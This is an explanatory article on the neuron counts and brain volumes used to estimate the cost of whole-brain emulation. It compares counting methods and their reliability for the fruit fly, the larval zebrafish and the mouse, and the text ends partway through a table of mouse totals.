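# Neuron counts and brain volumes in estimates of what it would take to emulate a brain

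## What the estimate needs, and the figures usually used

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model would reproduce the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. No one has yet built one for any animal. To estimate what it would take, researchers usually start with two quantities that biologists can measure, the number of neurons in the brain and the brain's volume, and use them to calculate the microscopes, storage and computers needed. The calculation is mostly multiplication, but its inputs are difficult to determine.

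Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. Most of them signal with spikes, which are pulses of voltage lasting about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels down a thin fibre, the axon, to the synapses, which are the junctions where the neuron meets other cells. There it usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. A mammalian neuron commonly has thousands of synapses, which differ in strength and change as the animal learns.

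A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice and follow every neuron from slice to slice. They have completed connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but have mapped only small pieces of mouse and human brain. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of the fly maps, which covers a male's whole central nervous system.

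### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), often called "the roadmap". It uses "simulation" for something that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for something that also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description.

They give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its input and O its output. The state changes according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and rule F. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. A simulation is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

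An emulation of a real brain probably cannot meet the strict definition. Two copies of a chaotic system diverge if they start in even slightly different states, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which a network of only three neurons was chaotic. They therefore fall back on a weaker standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original brain might have.

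*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the memory, or would report that there was none.

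A program that uses real wiring data is not necessarily an emulation either. In September 2026, people posted videos on social media of a "virtual fly", built on the male fly connectome, playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demos whose source code was available and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one demo said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalize to others.

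The distinction matters for the estimate because an emulation copies the brain's parts. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a brain could be emulated from a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without anyone understanding how the whole brain produces thought. If that is right, the size of the job follows from the number of parts, and counting neurons is a sensible place to start. The size of a simulation doesn't depend on the brain's size in this way, since a program that imitates a diarist only has to be large enough to produce the imitation.

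How much detail each part needs is an open question, and the roadmap's computing requirements vary by many orders of magnitude depending on the answer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), proposes that a model must at least include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell and work at the timescale of spikes. Each neuron must be at least a point neuron, a unit with electrical behaviour but no internal shape. If more detail turns out to be necessary, the neuron count enters the calculation in the same way, but each neuron requires more computation.

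### The two reference documents

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. It grew out of a workshop the institute held on 26 and 27 May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The purpose was to find out whether emulation was feasible, which technologies it would require and where the main uncertainties lay. Sandberg and Bostrom left ethics and personal identity aside and called the result "only a first draft".

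The 2025 report is the main attempt to update that draft. On the project page *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Schons recalls starting an article about brain emulation with Isaak Freeman in November 2024 and finding that they lacked the basis for half their claims. The article became a technical report of about 175 pages, with five authors and 41 other contributors. A preprint came out in October 2025, and the final version, with data and figures, in January 2026. The team also hopes to recruit people to a field that it puts at fewer than 500 researchers worldwide. That hope could influence its forecasts, but is less likely to affect its neuron counts and volumes, which come from other groups' published measurements.

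### From counts to costs

Three separate calculations start from the two measured quantities.

The neuron count is used to estimate the size of the computer. If a brain has N neurons, and the model of each neuron takes m bytes of memory and c operations per second, the computer needs N × m bytes and N × c operations per second. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts a fairly simple model neuron at 1 to 100 kilobytes and one to ten million operations per second. For a fly with 140,000 neurons, that comes to 0.14 to 14 gigabytes and at most 1.4 trillion operations per second, which a gaming computer can supply. The values of m and c depend on the number of synapses per neuron. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the wiring diagram accounts for most of the information in a human brain, so two brains with equal numbers of neurons can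 need quite different computers if one has many more synapses per neuron.

A brain's volume determines how much imaging it requires. A microscope records tissue as voxels, small cubes that are the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and the number of voxels is the brain's volume divided by the volume of one cube. With cubes 10 nanometres on a side, a cubic millimetre of tissue holds 10¹⁵ voxels. A fly brain of 0.04 mm³ therefore yields 4 × 10¹³ voxels, or 80 terabytes at two bytes each. The number of neurons does not affect this total, so a region full of blood vessels and long fibres requires as much imaging as an equal volume packed with cell bodies.

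The third calculation, for tracing, depends on both the number and the shape of the neurons. Software follows each neuron through the images but sometimes splits one cell into fragments or merges two cells into one, and people then correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and each takes at least 80 to 120 times as long, so proofreading a whole mouse brain takes at least 40,000 to 60,000 times as much work. While people still do the proofreading, a neuron count alone therefore greatly understates the labour. Better software could greatly reduce this work, and Schons expects proofreading to be "basically automated" in the coming years.

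None of the three calculations covers the recordings from living brains that modellers need to set the strengths and speeds in their equations. The project's three-page summary, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), names a shortage of such experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. The University of Warwick's press release *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a related proposal to rate a model's fidelity by the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it "rather than simply by neuron count". These are fair objections to using neuron count to measure progress, but they matter less when estimating what emulation would take, because the count still sets a minimum for what someone must scan, store and compute.

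### Four brains

Researchers most often do these calculations for the adult fruit fly, the larval zebrafish, the mouse and the human. The human brain is the eventual goal, and the other three are steps towards it.

The fly has complete connectomes and a large set of genetic tools for switching chosen neurons on and off. Its adult brain is stable, so an experiment can run for weeks without the brain growing. The zebrafish larva, usually studied five to seven days after fertilisation, is a vertebrate with a transparent brain. Researchers can image around 80 per cent of its neurons in the living animal, though only about once a second. The mouse is the standard laboratory mammal, and biologists know its cell types well. Light scatters too much in a brain of that size for anyone to record every neuron, so anyone emulating a mouse brain would instead have to infer much of what the neurons do from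 their structure.

The 2025 report covers a fifth animal, *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons but is less useful for scaling. Biologists have identified its neurons one by one, so nobody needs to estimate their number, and many of them signal with graded voltages instead of spikes. The volume the report gives, 0.002 mm³, is for the whole worm, not just its brain.

The neuron counts and volumes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the ratios follow by division.

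| Brain | Neurons | Volume | Neurons, relative to fly | Volume, relative to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 1 | 1 |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 0.7 | 2 |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 500 | 10,500–11,500 |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1,200 cm³ (1.2 million mm³) | 614,000 | 30 million |

The project's summary rounds the mouse's volume ratio to 10,000 and the human's neuron ratio to "about a million". Using the second figure to scale up a fly's cost by neuron count gives an answer more than 60 per cent too high. This error is avoidable, though small compared with some of the other uncertainties.

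The gap between the last two columns matters more. From fly to mouse, volume grows by a factor about 20 times larger than neuron number does, and from fly to human, about 50 times larger. Work that scales with volume, such as imaging, therefore grows much faster than work that scales with neuron number. There is no single figure for how much harder a human brain is to emulate than a fly's, even before any disagreement about biology.

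A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,600 to 2,900 times the volume. The 2026 memo uses a volume ratio of 2,400 because it assumes a mouse brain of 500 mm³. It estimates that scanning that brain would take 80 microscope-years, which scales to 192,000 microscope-years for a human brain. The lower ratio does not affect the human estimate as long as the scanning time and the ratio are based on the same mouse brain volume. Combining the scanning time from the memo with the ratio from the table, or the reverse, would introduce an error of 10 to 20 per cent.

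### How firm the starting values are

The figures in the table differ in how they were obtained and how precise they are. The fly's neuron count comes from reconstructions of whole brains, while the mouse and human counts come from samples, and the human figure of 86 billion is disputed. The human brain volume is a round value within a range of 1,000 to 1,400 cm³, so the ratio of human to fly brain volume could reasonably be anywhere from 25 to 35 million.

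The zebrafish volume looks like the weakest entry. Zanichelli and colleagues give it as 0.08 mm³, alongside three lengths, 400 by 800 by 250 micrometres. The volume is exactly the product of those lengths, so it is the volume of a box around the brain. Multiplying the report's dimensions for the human brain, 140 by 167 by 93 millimetres, gives about 2,170 cm³, 1.8 times the 1,200 cm³ in the table. A larval zebrafish brain may fill a different share of its box, but its true volume is probably well under 0.08 mm³.

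These figures appear in more than one source, but that does little to confirm them. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, published an article in May 2026 with the same neuron counts for fly, mouse and human as the 2025 report, but the article was about that report, and one of the report's authors works at the institute.

The estimate also depends on how much of a brain a "whole-brain" model must include, and the term has no standard meaning. The preprint of the 2025 report requires 90 per cent of the neurons, so a model of the human brain could leave out 8.6 billion. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up only a tenth of its volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A model could therefore omit more than half of the cortex's neurons and still meet the definition.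 The project's website has a stricter rule, 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume, and the volume requirement greatly reduces how much of the cortex a model could leave out.

Any such percentage also needs a reliable total. Published counts for the adult mouse run from 63 to 70 million neurons. A model with 63 million neurons would be complete by the lowest count but would only just qualify by the highest, at 90 per cent.

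## Counting neurons in the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish

Researchers can image the whole brain of a fruit fly or a week-old zebrafish, so they can count its neurons one by one instead of estimating from samples. Published totals still range from about 118,000 to 167,000 for the fly and from about 78,000 to 140,000 for the fish. The fly totals differ mainly because they include different things, while the fish totals are less settled.

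### From images to a count

After an electron microscope photographs every slice of a brain, software aligns the pictures and divides them into separate objects. Much of this work uses flood-filling networks, which start at one pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone*.

The software leaves many cells split into several objects, so a count of the raw objects would be far higher than the number of neurons. In *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain*, Svara, Förster and colleagues (2022) tuned their software to favor splits over mergers, because joining pieces is easier than separating merged cells. In a sample of 18 neurons from the tectum, a visual area, proofreaders needed an average of 98.5 mouse clicks per cell to repair splits and 2.8 to repair mergers.

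Counting nuclei avoids this problem, because a cell normally has exactly one nucleus, which is compact enough for software to find without tracing any branches. *3D reconstruction of cell nuclei in a full Drosophila brain* (Mu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) did this for an adult female fly. A neural network labelled each voxel as nucleus or not, a second program filled gaps where slices were missing or misaligned, and a third grouped touching nucleus voxels into 143,140 objects.

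To find out how many of these were real, Mu and colleagues sorted them by size and inspected every 250th, 572 in all. They judged 502 to be single nuclei inside the brain, at least half complete. Another 13 were clumps that contained 27 nuclei between them. The rest were mostly fragments, false detections or nuclei in loose tissue outside the brain. The sample therefore held 529 nuclei for 572 objects, which gives

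143,140 × 529 / 572 ≈ 132,400.

A separate check of the 200 largest objects turned up 41 clumps made of about 500 nuclei, which raised the estimate to 133,000, give or take 3,000. Annotators also searched 2,020 small image regions for nuclei that the software had missed. They found eight, but the software had detected each of them on another slice.

A count of nuclei includes cells other than neurons, chiefly glia, which support the neurons. Mu and colleagues looked at the shapes of the 502 sampled cells and judged 438 of them, or 87 per cent, to be unambiguously neurons. They treat that share as a minimum.

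A nucleus count also misses neurons whose cell bodies lie outside the imaged tissue. A smell receptor neuron in a fly's antenna, for example, sends its axon into the brain but keeps its nucleus in the antenna. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) therefore combined two methods in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. They used nuclei to account for cells with bodies inside the central nervous system. For cells with bodies outside it, they checked that every axon in the nerves leaving it belonged to a traced neuron. Counting axons is riskier than counting nuclei because, if the software splits an axon in two and nobody rejoins the pieces, the neuron can be counted twice and there is no nucleus to check against.

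### The fruit fly

The usual figure of about 140,000 neurons comes from FlyWire, an online project in which laboratories and volunteers proofread a map of one adult female fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reported 139,255 neurons. The table also gives narrower and wider counts.

| Neurons included | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
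| Female, wholly inside the central brain | 32,388 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Female, wholly inside the brain, with optic lobes | 118,501 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Female, as above, plus neurons that enter or leave the brain | 139,255 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Female, brain and nerve cord, one visual layer missing | 155,916 | Bates and colleagues |
| Male, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | Berg and colleagues |

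The optic lobes, which process vision, account for the large difference between the first two rows. The increase to 139,255 comes mostly from about 19,000 neurons whose cell bodies are outside the brain. Of these, 11,399 are light receptors, 5,375 are other sensory neurons and 2,362 are ascending neurons, which run up from the nerve cord. About 1,500 more have cell bodies in the brain and send axons out of it, mostly down to the cord.

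This explains why Mu and colleagues, who worked on the same images as FlyWire, found only 133,000 nuclei, fewer than FlyWire's number of neurons, even though some of those nuclei belong to glia. Only about 120,000 of FlyWire's neurons have their cell bodies in the brain. That is 90 per cent of the nuclei, which fits the minimum of 87 per cent. Two different methods therefore give consistent counts for this one brain, and its total seems reliable.

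An emulation could reasonably use either 120,000 or 139,000 neurons, depending on whether it needs to compute the sensory neurons. A model that starts from light falling on the eye has to compute them, but one that receives its sensory signals as a list of spikes arriving along each nerve does not. Leaving out the optic lobes would reduce the number of neurons much further, but their boundary is imprecise. Mu and colleagues found that moving their dividing plane by 10 micrometres could change the count on either side by as many as 4,000 nuclei.

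FlyWire's total has also grown with proofreading. Version 630 contained 127,978 neurons, and version 783, which Dorkenwald and colleagues describe, contains 139,255. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from the earlier version were light receptors. A model built from version 630 would have 92 per cent of the later total, enough to pass the 90 per cent test for a whole-brain model in the preprint by Zanichelli and colleagues but not the 95 per cent test on their website.

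Estimates made before these maps were much rougher. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018), which first presented the images that FlyWire uses, describes the fly as having a "100,000-neuron brain". Mu and colleagues describe the early neuron numbers as anecdotal and note that two groups who dissolved fly brains and counted the nuclei got 88,300 and 217,000 cells.

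In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) counted 166,691 neurons in the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, including sensory axons, but detected only 141,780 neuronal nuclei. The difference of about 25,000 presumably consists mainly of sensory neurons with cell bodies in the eyes, antennae, legs and wings.

Berg and colleagues are confident that they have essentially every traceable neuron. They proofread every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, matched 98.9 per cent of the neuronal nuclei to a proofread neuron, and got counts consistent with earlier maps. A thin sensory axon with few connections and no nucleus in the images could still have escaped the first two checks. They also report that they could not reconstruct a small number of cells because of damage at the edge of the sample and software errors.

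An earlier version of the preprint gave a total of 166,696 neurons. The abstract of the journal article, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, rounds this to 166,700.

Bates and colleagues put the nerve cord at about 20,000 neurons, while subtracting the female brain count from the male total leaves 27,436. Part of the difference may come from the sensory axons of the legs, wings and abdomen, which some counts assign to the cord and others leave out. Ascending and descending neurons run through the neck and have parts in both the brain and the cord, so adding a brain count from one dataset to a cord count from another will count more than 3,000 of them twice.

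The map by Bates and colleagues avoids this because it covers the brain and cord of a single female. It has 155,916 neurons, some of them only roughly proofread. The sample lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the optic lobe, which Bates and colleagues estimate would add about 9,390 neurons. That brings the total to about 165,300, within 1 per cent of the male total. This agreement would mean less if the male map also lacked the lamina, as Bates and colleagues state. But Berg and colleagues, who know their own sample best, mention losing only some light receptors there.

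Sex seems to change the total very little. Berg and colleagues found 262 neuron types that only the male has, 69 that only the female has, and 114 that differ in form between the sexes. Together these make up 4.8 per cent of the male central brain and 2.4 per cent of the female one. The central brain has a few tens of thousands of neurons, so the difference is probably about a thousand. But each map describes one animal, and nobody yet knows how much neuron number varies from fly to fly.

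### The larval zebrafish

The figure of about 100,000 for the zebrafish has a weaker basis. At least one derivation of it starts with a 2003 study by Hill and colleagues of how the pollutant dioxin affects the developing brain. The BioNumbers database entry *Number of neurons in larval brain of Zebrafish (168 hours post fertilization)* gives their result as 78,049 neurons, with a standard deviation of 5,742. Hill and colleagues multiplied the brain's volume by a measured density of neurons, so the result is an estimate based on sampling.

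A later review, *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*, cites Hill and colleagues for "approximately 100,000 neurons" in fish four to seven days old, which is 28 per cent more than they found. The review also applies the number to the whole nervous system, although Hill and colleagues measured only the brain.

Electron microscopy has since produced higher numbers, but some of them are counts of all cells.

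| Age | What the number covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | All nuclei, brain without retinas | 121,956 | Svara and colleagues |
| 6 days | Neurons, draft map of the whole brain | about 140,000 | Janelia |
| 7 days | All cell bodies in brain, upper spinal cord and nearby ganglia | 187,053 | Petkova and colleagues |
| 7 days | The cells among these that are classed as neurons | at least 116,000 | Petkova and colleagues |

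Svara and colleagues call their 121,956 objects "putative nuclei" and do not divide them into neurons and other cells. But *Whole ZFish brain imaged at EM*, a forum post that reproduces a commentary on the work, refers to "121,000 neurons to proofread".

Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, used synapses to identify neurons in their dataset, Fish1. They used software to find synapses on the pieces of axon and dendrite (the branches that receive signals) still attached to each cell body. About 110,000 cells received at least one synapse on a dendrite. Another 6,000 received none but made at least one from an axon. They classed these 116,000 cells, 62 per cent of the total, as neurons, and the other 71,000 as glia, immature neurons or cells that the software had traced badly.

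Petkova and colleagues call 116,000 a lower bound, because a real neuron fails their test if the software has cut off its branches. They are probably right, but the test can also count cells that aren't neurons. They estimate that about 15 per cent of the detected synapses are false, and a single false synapse could be enough for a glial cell to be counted as a neuron. Proofreading should settle this, but they have proofread only about 1,500 cells so far.

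If the same 62 per cent applied to the fish that Svara and colleagues imaged, it would have about 76,000 neurons, close to the 2003 estimate. Since 62 per cent is meant as a minimum, the true number is probably higher.

The largest neuron count comes from Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project by the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google to map the brain of a fish whose activity they had already recorded. The project page gives about 140,000 neurons for a six-day-old larva, without a breakdown by region or an account of how the team told neurons from other cells. Google Research's *Open datasets* describes the map as the first complete connectome for a vertebrate and says that the draft was finished in 2026. Janelia's page, however, describes the work as incomplete, with annotators still partway through about 35 person-years of proofreading. Janelia plans to release a series of numbered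 snapshots, and the count could change with each one.

Google Research also reports that ZAPBench, a test of how well models can predict a zebrafish's brain activity, includes recordings from more than 70,000 neurons. This number counts only the cells that the microscope and software could follow in a living fish, so it is smaller than the brain's total. The ZAPBench fish appears to be the one that the Fish Fire&Wire team is mapping. If so, the recording covers only about half of the fish's 140,000 neurons, well short of the 80 per cent coverage usually given for larval zebrafish.

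The figure of 100,000 neurons for the larval zebrafish is still usable as a rough estimate, but the newer maps suggest that it is somewhat low. With 140,000 neurons, the larva would have as many as the adult fly instead of 30 per cent fewer, and a model of it would need 40 per cent more memory. This correction is modest compared with the uncertainty in memory per neuron, for which estimates differ by a factor of 100.

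Age makes a much larger difference. Researchers commonly put the adult zebrafish brain at about 10 million neurons, roughly 70 to 100 times the larval figure. This round number is less reliable than the larval counts, but even if the true number were a third of that, the adult would have more than 20 times as many neurons as the larva. Emulating a larval zebrafish brain would therefore involve only a small fraction of the neurons needed to emulate an adult's. The fly brain also gains neurons with age. Dorkenwald and colleagues give 3,000 for a newly hatched larva and 139,255 for the adult.

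The larva is probably adding neurons between days five and seven as well, but the existing datasets cannot show how fast. The seven-day fish has 53 per cent more cell bodies than the five-day fish has nuclei, but its total also includes part of the spinal cord and the ganglia, and a different team did the count with different software.

### Quoting a count

Anyone who uses one of these numbers in an estimate should give five details with it:

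1. The animal's age, in days for a larva.
2. Its sex, if it is an adult. Zebrafish a week old do not yet differ visibly by sex.
3. The parts of the body covered, including whether the total takes in the optic lobes or retinas, the nerve cord or spinal cord, and any ganglia.
4. The kind of cell. A count of nuclei or cell bodies includes glia, and a count of neurons may include some with cell bodies elsewhere.
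5. The dataset and its version.

FlyWire version 783 includes 139,255 neurons in the central brain and optic lobes of one adult female fruit fly, counting sensory and ascending neurons with cell bodies elsewhere. The Fish1 preprint of June 2025 gives a count of at least 116,000 neurons in the brain, upper spinal cord and nearby ganglia of one seven-day-old zebrafish larva.

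## Counting neurons in the mouse by sampling

No one has counted every neuron in a mammal's brain, because existing electron microscope maps cover only small pieces of the brain. Light microscopes can image the whole brain in less detail. Murakami and colleagues (2018) made a mouse brain transparent, expanded it with a chemical solution, and imaged it to build an atlas that records individual cells as points. To count neurons from such an atlas, someone still has to identify which cells are neurons.

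The usual mouse total of about 70 million neurons comes from sampling, which researchers do in two main ways. In stereology, they count cells in selected parts of thin brain slices. With the isotropic fractionator, they dissolve the brain and count cell nuclei in drops of the liquid. Fractionator counts for adult mice run from about 50 to 70 million, a wider range than the commonly quoted 63 to 70 million.

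### Stereology

Anyone who counts nuclei in slices has to deal with those that the knife cut through, because both pieces look like nuclei and the same cell can count twice. Repetto, Monti and colleagues (2016), in *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis*, describe an early remedy, Abercrombie's correction:

P = A × M / (L + M)

Here A is the number of nuclei visible in a slice, M is the slice's thickness, L is the average length of a nucleus measured through the slice, and P is the corrected count. If the slices are 20 micrometres thick and the nuclei 5 micrometres long, the correction lowers the count by a fifth.

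Modern stereology replaces the correction with a rule about which nuclei to count:

1. Cut the region into slices of equal thickness and keep, say, every tenth one, starting from a random slice.
2. Place small counting frames at regular intervals across each slice.
3. At each frame, focus down through the tissue and count a neuron only if its top comes into focus within a set depth. Each neuron has one top, so it can count only once.
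4. Divide the count by the fraction of the region sampled.

If researchers count the neurons in a tenth of the slices, within a fiftieth of their area and half their thickness, they have sampled a thousandth of the region, so a count of 2,000 implies a total of 2 million. Alternatively, they can multiply the density of neurons in the samples by the region's volume. Either estimate can be wrong if the tissue shrinks unevenly during preparation.

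The main difficulty for whole brains is that neurons are packed much more tightly in some places than in others. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) gives masses and neuron counts for 19 mice that work out to about 470,000 neurons per milligram in the cerebellum and 44,000 in the cerebral cortex. The ratio can be much larger in other mammals, and was more than a hundred to one in the African elephant described in *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

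This makes the total sensitive to where the samples fall. If someone scattered 100 sampling sites at random through one of those mouse brains, about 14 would land in the cerebellum. If 17 did, the estimate for the whole brain would be about 11 per cent too high. Spacing the sites regularly reduces this error. Sampling each region separately also reduces it, but a whole brain has many regions, and each needs its own slices, boundaries and counts.

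As a result, most stereological studies of mice cover a single region. Fu, Rusznak and colleagues (2012), in *Cellular composition characterizing postnatal development and maturation of the mouse brain*, looked for stereological counts to compare with their own and found few, mostly of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. These were hard to compare because the mice differed in strain, sex and age.

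### The isotropic fractionator

Herculano-Houzel and Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator in 2005. It turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of nuclei, which destroys the brain's structure but removes the problem of uneven density. They first applied it to the rat and found about 200 million neurons among 330 million cells. The same method later produced the estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain.

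Fu and colleagues used a typical version of the procedure. They ran a fixative through each mouse's blood vessels, removed the brain, left it in fixative for three weeks and cut it into five parts. They then ground each part in a detergent solution, which broke down the cells but left the fixed nuclei whole. A dye called DAPI made every nucleus glow under the microscope. Two people independently counted the nuclei in small samples on a slide with a grid, and repeated this until their counts varied by less than 15 per cent.

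That gives the number of cells. To find the share that were neurons, they treated another portion of the liquid with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. They examined at least 500 nuclei in each sample and counted how many contained NeuN.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the cortex of one mouse yields 10 millilitres of suspension, and four samples of 0.1 microlitres contain 148, 161, 155 and 140 nuclei. These are realistic numbers. The protocol in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* calls for between 60 and 300 nuclei per sample. The average is 151, and the whole suspension is 100,000 times the size of a sample, so the cortex has 15.1 million cells. If 172 of 520 nuclei carry NeuN, then

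15.1 million × 172 / 520 ≈ 5.0 million neurons.

Random error alone is about 4 per cent for the number of cells and 6 per cent for the share that are neurons, or 7 per cent combined. The neuron count is therefore 5.0 million, give or take 0.4 million. In the cerebellum, more than 80 per cent of cells are neurons, so the share is more precise and the combined error is below 5 per cent.

Counting more nuclei reduces these errors, but not those made while preparing the suspension. Too little grinding leaves clumps and too much breaks nuclei apart, and both tend to lower the count. Valério-Gomes, Guimarães and colleagues (2018), in *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain*, ground soft tissue such as the cerebellum for 5 minutes and tougher parts such as the brainstem for 15. They also rinsed the grinder and added the rinse to the suspension, so that nuclei left on the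 glass would be counted. Losses during the NeuN staining matter less because that step supplies only a ratio, which they distort only if neurons are lost at a different rate from other cells.

A few types of neuron lack NeuN, including the cerebellum's large output neurons (Purkinje cells) and the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb, which processes smell. Fu and colleagues consider these too rare to affect the totals. Goriely (2024) adds in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that neurons contain more NeuN as they mature, so a count in a young animal could miss some.

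The cuts between regions are another source of error. Valério-Gomes and colleagues removed the paraflocculus, a small lobe of the cerebellum, from every brain because dissection often damaged it. An imprecise cut distorts the counts for small pieces most. The mice were inbred and nearly identical genetically, yet the standard deviation of the neuron count was 57 per cent of the average in the front of the cortex, compared with 8 per cent in the whole brain.

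### How reliable the counts are

Most published tests measure whether people get the same answer when they count the same material again. Young, Flaherty and colleagues (2012), in *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue*, had an experienced person repeat counts on 32 samples from a baboon. The repeats varied by 7.2 per cent on average, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 (a value of 1 means all the variation came from real differences between samples). A flow cytometer, which counts glowing nuclei as they pass a laser, was more consistent, with 4.0 per cent variation and a correlation of 0.99.

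This is good repeatability, but nuclei lost during grinding would be missing from every repeat, so comparing the fractionator with a different method is more informative. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, used the fractionator and a flow cytometer on the main visual area of a chimpanzee's right hemisphere, and stereology on the left. The methods agreed, which is evidence from one area in one animal that the fractionator can work well in a mammal.

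In the 2015 study of 19 mice, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues processed the left and right halves of each brain separately. The two halves of the cerebellum weighed about the same, but the left had 3.1 million more neurons on average, or 18 per cent of its total. They report this as a difference between the sides, but a small, consistent difference in how they handled the two halves would produce the same result. Goriely thinks there is "no real information about the variability of the method itself".

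### Testing the method on the fruit fly

Sampling can be tested more strictly in the fly because researchers have counted its nuclei directly from images. In *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, Raji and Potter (2021) adapted the fractionator for insects and found 217,120 cells in a fruit fly's brain, 199,380 of them neurons. They wrote that a complete map of the fly brain would one day provide an independent measure of the method's accuracy.

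That map now exists, and the counts do not match it. The imaged brain has about 133,000 nuclei, including about 120,000 that belong to neurons, so Raji and Potter's figures are more than 60 per cent too high. Even if their dissected brains had kept every sensory neuron that FlyWire includes, their neuron count would be 43 per cent too high. Differences between individual flies are unlikely to explain the gap, since the traced totals for a male and a female agree to within about 1 per cent.

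Godfrey and colleagues (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, used the same general method, mainly on ants, bees and wasps. The other fractionator count for the fruit fly, the 88,300 cells that Mu and colleagues cite, is about a third too low. Both groups counted all cells, so glia do not explain why one figure is 2.5 times the other. The retinas do not explain it either, because Godfrey and colleagues' protocol left them attached, which should have raised the count.

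Raji and Potter's error was also much larger in the central brain than in the optic lobes. They found about 101,000 neurons in the central brain, three times the 32,388 that lie wholly inside it in FlyWire, but only about 25 per cent too many in the optic lobes. They may have cut the brain in a slightly different place, but that could hardly add almost 70,000 neurons to the central part. A mistake in the volume of the suspension would have inflated both counts by the same proportion, so it cannot be the only cause.

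The reported precision doesn't reveal these problems, because the method gave similar wrong answers each time. Raji and Potter give a standard error of 3,400 neurons, less than 2 per cent, based on 15 batches of three brains. Their counts for the separate parts add up to within about 5 per cent of the count for the whole.

The test doesn't carry over directly to mice. A fly brain is so small that Raji and Potter stained it before grinding and ended up with only 10 microlitres of liquid from three brains. Their counts varied by 25 per cent when they started from single brains and by 8 per cent when they used batches of three. A mouse brain yields tens of millions of nuclei, so a small loss matters less. Still, the fly results are a good reason not to treat a small standard error as evidence that a count is accurate. A constant error does less harm when researchers only want to compare animals,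 as Barrett and Godfrey (2026) did with male and female bees in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*.

### Totals for the mouse

In 2006 Herculano-Houzel's group used the fractionator on Swiss mice, a common laboratory strain, and counted about 70 million neurons. Later counts fall into a high group and a low group.

| Count | Strain and age | Neurons | Olfactory bulb included? |
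|---|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel's group, 2006 | Swiss, adult | about 70 million | no |
| Fu and colleagues | C57BL/6J, 4 weeks | 57 million | yes |
| Fu and colleagues | C57BL/6J, 15 weeks | 69 million | yes |
| Fu and colleagues | C57BL/6J, 40 weeks | 63 million | yes |
| Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2015 | Swiss, 2 months | 47.5 million | no |
| Valério-Gomes and colleagues | C57BL/6, 13–14 weeks | 50.4 million | yes |

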